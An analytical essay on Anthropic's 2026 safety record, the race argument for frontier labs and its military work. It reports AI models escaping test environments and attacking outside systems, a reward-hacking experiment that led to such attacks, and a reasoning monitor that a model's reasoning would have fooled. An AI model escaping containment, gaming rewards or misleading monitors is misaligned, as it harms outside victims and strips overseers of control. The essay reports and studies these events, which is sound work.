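Anthropic found the first signs of the breaches in July, a week before it disclosed them. It then paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model learns by earning rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, reported that both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still paused until they had a manual review or a better monitor.

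The company now runs a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards must agree to new rules. Their test systems have no internet access by default, and the testers must check this before each evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits and watch the run live. These are fairly basic precautions, and Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense. A security drive that began in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

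That drive included moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move as part of the response to the breaches, but most of the engineers' teams had met their goals by early summer.

According to the August post, by spring Anthropic was also producing new training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. enikos.gr's *Anthropic*, drawing on The Guardian, quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, who compared the company to a factory running faster than its quality control.

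Flawed training may have contributed to the breaches, but this is unproven. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, the model attacked simulated outside systems. The company's released models behaved less badly in the same tests. However, the September assessment found no single root cause, and biased reasoning had not increased during training.

The new monitoring has at least one serious gap. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. But a separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

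### Comparison with OpenAI, Google and Meta

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | Who found it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | September 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | April or later | Anthropic, on July 24 | July 30 |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | July 25–28 | AISI, on July 28 | August 4 |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |

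OpenAI's incident was more alarming as a sign of what models can do. Its models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, with a large group of agents taking part, whereas each Claude model worked alone and used a connection that people had left open. Anthropic's models reached more victims. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Discloses Hacking Incidents Amid Alarm Over OpenAI Autonomous Cyberattacks* counts two outside companies in OpenAI's case. Anthropic's breaches also went unnoticed for much longer, which reflects worse on its oversight.

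Once they had something to disclose, the companies disclosed it at about the same speed. SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack without naming a culprit and that OpenAI took responsibility five days later. Anthropic published six days after finding its first three incidents. Anthropic deserves more credit for candor, because its victims hadn't noticed and it could probably have kept quiet. But it started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the January breach took about eight months to become public.

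Both companies also paused some of their work. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares Anthropic's pause in training with a two-week pause at OpenAI and judges Anthropic's smaller in scale. OpenAI also kept a significant number of workloads on hold until it could move them to more secure systems.

Google and Meta are harder to assess on either measure. AISI tested seven models and recorded unsanctioned actions by only two, but its summary doesn't name the other five. A lack of reports from a company wouldn't show that its models had behaved better, since Anthropic also had nothing to report until it read its transcripts.

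### The Pentagon dispute

The July grade reflects Anthropic's military work, which the panel considered under current harms. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed those bans and began seeking defense partnerships, as xAI and Mistral were already doing.

Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, two limits it calls red lines. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of the model, the company refused and lost the contract. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei, in his reply to Calvin, counted the dispute among the company's costly stands.

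The refusal counts in Anthropic's favor because it is some of the best evidence that the company sometimes puts principle ahead of revenue. Many of Anthropic's promises concern what it would do in some future emergency, but here a powerful customer demanded that it drop its limits, and it gave up the business instead. It acted alone, without waiting for its competitors to accept the same limits.

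However, the two lines still allow a great deal of military work. Anthropic had already given up the broader ban and was defending its remaining restrictions. A company that had kept the ban would not have been in this dispute. The refusal will do little to reassure someone who objects to any military use.

### The Minab strike

The panel criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the American military campaign there. The strike reportedly killed about 120 children. The Future of Life Institute describes Claude's involvement as reported, not established. It is not publicly known whether Claude helped select the target, contributed much less directly, or had no part in the strike.

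Asked about the company's possible role, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. He also said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a person had made the final decision.

He may be right about the rule. Anthropic's limit concerns weapons that act without a person's decision, so it would permit a strike that an officer approved on a model's advice. The limit is therefore a weak protection for civilians, because an officer who is rushed or trusts the software too much can approve a bad recommendation without violating it.

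His two answers are also hard to reconcile. If Anthropic doesn't know how the military used Claude, it has to take the military's word that a person made the decision. The same would be true of domestic surveillance. It is easier to verify that Anthropic held a red line in a contract negotiation than that the customer respected it afterward, when the customer controls the information and much of it may be classified.

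The panel recommended that Anthropic establish stronger safeguards for military use. One useful step would be a contractual right to learn whether Claude was involved in any strike that kills civilians and, if so, what Claude did. The Pentagon might well refuse, and Anthropic would then have to decide whether to give up another contract.

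## The reply that relative adequacy is what matters

If Anthropic gives up a military contract, another developer can take it. Many of the company's defenders argue that, similarly, other developers could take its place if it stopped building frontier AI. They can accept that Anthropic earned its C+, that it broke a promise and that its models attacked outsiders' computers, and still think the world is better off with the company than without it.

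### The argument for taking part

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explains why he left a large grantmaker in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and thinks Anthropic could well be the company responsible. He still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm. A frontier developer can do some useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying the most capable models and showing governments their dangers, and he considers Anthropic unusually likely to do them. He thinks this outweighs the harm Anthropic does by adding to the AI race, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be".

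In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karnofsky argues more bluntly that too many people in AI don't want to slow down. He expects they would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to recruit. He predicts only "a slight slowing down" even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies.

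Both men have money at stake, though readers can still judge their reasoning on its merits. 80,000 Hours notes that Karnofsky's marriage to an Anthropic co-founder means people cannot see him as independent. In the comments under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith wrote that he would accept company stock for now, which he admitted gave him a conflict of interest.

The full defense combines four claims:

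- If Anthropic stopped, less careful companies would lead.
- Other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices.
- Customers, staff and governments have to choose among the companies that exist.
- A standard that no company meets can't guide any decision.

### If Anthropic stopped

An invented example shows how much depends on what rivals would do. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all three avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 27.1%. Then a fourth, more careful developer enters, with a risk of 4%.

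| Situation (invented figures) | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers at 10% | 1 − 0.9³ | 27.1% |
| The careful developer joins them | 1 − 0.9³ × 0.96 | 30.0% |
| The careful developer replaces one of them | 1 − 0.9² × 0.96 | 22.2% |

If the newcomer joins without reducing the others' risk, the world becomes more dangerous, even though the newcomer is by far the most careful of the four. To offset its own risk, it would have to reduce the risk from each of the other three to below about 8.8%. If only one of them followed its example, that company's risk would have to fall below 6.25%.

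Nobody can be sure in advance whether a newcomer will replace a rival. With these figures, the newcomer would need at least a 37.5% chance of doing so to avoid raising the expected risk. Even if it did replace a rival, it could also make the remaining two hurry, and if their risk rose from 10% to about 12.9% each, the benefit would be gone.

The example also assumes that failures are independent, but real developers use similar methods and might all fail for the same reason. If their failures overlapped completely, the total would be 10% in all three situations, and the careful developer would make no difference.

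Anthropic's founding seems to have added a frontier developer rather than replaced one. OpenAI kept building frontier models after Anthropic's seven founders left, and it has set most of the capability records on Epoch AI's index. It is hard to name another company that would have become a frontier developer if Anthropic had not been founded.

Closing the company now would have different effects from never having started it. Its customers would need another supplier, its rivals could buy the computing power it had ordered, and some of its staff would join those rivals. This supports Karnofsky's prediction, although he accepts that AI progress would slow somewhat because some people would stop working on AI.

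Carlsmith adds that anyone imagining a world without Anthropic should ask what its staff would be doing instead. Anthropic employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, and they might do more good spread across governments, nonprofits and other companies. He admits that his own comparison could mislead for this reason.

Critics often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all slowed down. If so, a company that races is part of the problem. Karnofsky rejects this description because he thinks some rivals don't believe in the danger, or would accept it for a chance to win. He compares Anthropic to someone in the wilderness who fights back against tigers. Carlsmith similarly argues that even if you should act as you would want everyone who reasons like you to act, this gives you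 little reason to stop when your rivals will keep racing regardless.

Events since then have weakened this argument a little. In September, the leaders of several rival companies expressed support for pacing frontier AI development, though they have not agreed to slow down. City AM reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep pushing ahead. If he is right, the race is at least partly a coordination problem.

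Karnofsky's argument requires only one capable rival that is determined to continue. The size of Anthropic's lead over that rival then matters, because Anthropic could slow down by that much without falling behind. In June, Anthropic warned that if a slowdown lets "the least cautious actors" catch up, everyone could be less safe. That risk is a good reason not to give up the whole lead, but it doesn't show how much of a lead the company needs.

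Anthropic also has choices other than racing or shutting down. It could stay a few months behind the frontier and compete on price or design, or delay particular models, as it did with Mythos. Comparing today's Anthropic with no Anthropic doesn't show whether a slower Anthropic would be better than either. The company is currently delaying pretraining of its next model, which may provide a little evidence, since outsiders can watch whether a rival uses the time to pull ahead.

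### Which practices spread

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it claimed some success in influencing others. It wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the policy's first version, and that some companies had introduced classifiers like its own against bioweapons. It also took some credit for the laws that draw on such frameworks.

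The record is mixed once it includes practices that didn't spread and promises that companies later weakened.

| What Anthropic did | What other companies did | Evidence of Anthropic's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Eleven followed | Fairly good, though METR was also promoting the idea |
| Built classifiers against bioweapons | Some built similar ones, according to Anthropic | Weak, since Anthropic names no companies |
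| Named an executive risk officer | None of the other 11 companies that SaferAI's method covered in 2025 documented a similar role | None |
| Published system prompts and a specification of model behavior | None of the other eight companies in the 2026 index published both | None |
| Widened its exception for careless competitors | OpenAI added a similar clause six months later | Timing only |
| Dropped its pause commitment | Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened theirs | Timing only, and Google may have acted earlier |
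| Offered outside evaluators ongoing access | OpenAI promised to do the same | Strong for the promise |

Publishing a framework is fairly easy, which probably helps explain why so many companies did it. This roughly fits Karnofsky's argument in the 80,000 Hours interview that a developer can get large benefits for a very small "safety tax", and that its rivals will adopt measures that don't make them less competitive. But companies don't adopt every easy measure. System prompts are easy to publish, and few companies do it. The pause commitment was potentially the most burdensome measure, and it didn't last even at Anthropic.

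Karnofsky used to expect companies to compete over the text of their policies. He now thinks a company with committed employees does something good, and the others then match the parts outsiders can see. If he is right, a rival could copy the format of a Risk Report without doing the work behind it, so copying will help most where outsiders can check that work.

Laws matter more than imitation because they also bind companies that don't care about their reputation. Informed outsiders disagree about Anthropic's record on legislation. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses the company of trying to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight, but reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* rated its dealings with lawmakers as generally positive. Both could be partly right, since a company can support a law in general and lobby against its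 most demanding provisions.

Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which summarizes reporting by Axios, quotes Max Tegmark as saying that the race might not have escalated if AI companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care a great deal about what companies can do without slowing down, so they find it much easier to require something a developer already does. On that view, Anthropic helps most by going first. But he says that no law has come close to requiring a pause or specific ambitious safeguards.

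In the invented example, the careful developer had to cut its rivals' risk by about an eighth. Nobody has measured how much a published framework reduces the chance of catastrophe, so nobody can say whether Anthropic has had that much influence.

### Choosing among existing companies

A business that needs an AI model now has to buy from an existing company, and a ranking helps it choose. But not everyone rewards the same behavior. Customers may sometimes reward caution. Atlas Daily reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's demands. However, The National reported in November that Anthropic was still in a legal battle with the White House over its restrictions on military use.

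Critics think ranking first also invites safety-washing. The November statement accuses Anthropic of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while it weakens its commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the Center for AI Safety led the statement and that more than 1,000 people signed it within a week. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued in comments reported by Exame that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier promises. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing.

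An accurate ranking can still mislead. A customer may read that Anthropic is the safest AI company and remember only that it is safe. An engineer who would otherwise avoid dangerous technology may join the top-ranked company and spend years making its models more capable. The good reputation would then bring more money and talent into the AI race.

Whether this counts as safety-washing depends on whether Anthropic's advantages reduce the largest risks, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic only ties with OpenAI on existential safety, the index's domain closest to the danger that worries Anthropic most. But Anthropic's alignment research targets this kind of risk, and raters give it a lot of credit for that work.

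Defenders can answer that hiding the ranking wouldn't make anyone safer and would remove a reward for doing better. They can also point out that many of Anthropic's staff talk openly about the danger. Carlsmith says the company might help cause human extinction, which makes it hard to accuse him of making it look safe. He published his reasons for joining partly so that people wouldn't take his new job as an endorsement of everything the company does.

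This reply defends the staff better than it defends the company. According to Mint, Anthropic's share filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, which is the process critics fear most.

Raters and journalists could reduce the problem by always giving the grade with the rank, because "first, with a C+" is much harder to mistake for "safe" than "first" alone.

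### A standard nobody meets

If every company fails a test, customers can't use the results to choose between them. Karnofsky adds that impossible standards can do harm, because people forced to work toward them may satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose. He would like companies to reduce risk as much as they can for a given cost to the business.

Critics reply that a standard tied to competitors drops when those competitors become less safe. Anthropic could lose 0.38 grade points on the index and still tie with OpenAI for first place. The index's evaluators have already accused four developers of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). If the leading companies all weaken their safety commitments together, their ranking can stay the same while the danger grows.

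The counterfactual argument has the same weakness. In the invented example, replacing one of the 10% developers with a 9% developer lowers the total risk from 27.1% to 26.3%. The argument would therefore support a company that was barely better than the one it replaced, however dangerous both were, and it includes no point at which the company should stop.

Carlsmith and Karnofsky both think Anthropic could reach a point where it should stop even if other companies don't. Carlsmith wishes he were more confident that it would. In remarks quoted under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Karnofsky says he would stop if he believed an AI could do unlimited harm and saw concrete signs that it wanted to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, including whether the public and other companies would take it seriously. A company should probably expect unclear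 signs, in which case his decision would again depend heavily on what others do.

Defenders can fairly say that Anthropic still promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do, but these don't include most of the stronger ones.

A standard that nobody meets can still guide decisions. SaferAI's criteria, for instance, give Anthropic a fairly clear list of practices to copy from its competitors. Someone can also use an absolute standard, but not a ranking, to reject every available option.

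Anthropic itself defines success by an absolute standard. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* has a chapter titled "AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law". Being more careful than OpenAI would not make safety a universal practice or give it legal backing.

### Why the two sides talk past each other

One reader of Carlsmith's post called it "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and was amazed that he took the job. Carlsmith had written that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. But he thought that Anthropic should not necessarily shut down unilaterally in the actual world.

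These views are consistent because they address different questions. In the invented example, a careful developer that replaces a rival lowers the risk of catastrophe from 27.1% to 22.2%. A defender who compares the options will prefer 22.2%. A critic who accepts the same numbers but asks whether anyone should be allowed to run a greater than one-in-five risk will say no.

Whether Anthropic's conduct is acceptable and whether its employees make the world safer are separate questions, and it is a mistake to use the answer to one to settle the other. Some employees may make the world safer even if the company's conduct is unacceptable.

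The reader who criticized Carlsmith also accused him of ignoring an obvious alternative, which was to oppose Anthropic and work toward an international treaty to rein in all the companies. A comparison can mislead if it leaves out the best option, but Carlsmith had considered campaigning for restraint from outside. He argued that people inside a company can sometimes promote restraint just as well.

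### Which decisions need which standard

Someone deciding where to work mostly needs a relative standard, but the comparison should include jobs outside AI companies. Carlsmith doesn't think a person must settle whether Anthropic is good for the world before joining, but he accepts that a new employee will, by default, strengthen whatever the company is already doing. So a person who thinks Anthropic is harmful needs a specific reason to expect their work to be an exception. A safety researcher may have one, while an engineer who makes training faster probably doesn't. Some people also refuse to do certain work whatever the alternatives, which is a coherent absolute standard.

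A new employee should also be able to leave. Carlsmith plans to manage his money so that he can afford to quit or to lose the value of his Anthropic stock. That seems wise for anyone who joins because they expect to object when it matters.

Customers need a relative standard for most purposes, but for some uses they also need a minimum. A hospital shouldn't let a model that makes too many mistakes set drug doses just because other models make more. The hospital can keep having people set the doses instead.

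Regulators need an absolute standard to decide how much risk to allow. Comparisons between companies can show regulators what is already feasible, and make it harder for a developer to claim that a safeguard would ruin its business. But if a law requires only the best current practice, the leading company sets its own standard and has a reason not to raise it. Karnofsky sees no way to reduce the risk to a low level unless government policy plays an important role.

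The clearest case for an absolute standard is the decision whether to permit the development of superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it now is that someone else might do it anyway. A company can make that argument because it can't stop its rivals. An authority that could stop every company would have no reason to let Anthropic continue just because the others were worse.

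No authority can stop AI companies in every country. The United States can stop those on its own territory but not those in China, so the argument that somebody less careful would take the lead applies to countries as well as companies. An agreement that each country could verify would largely answer that argument.
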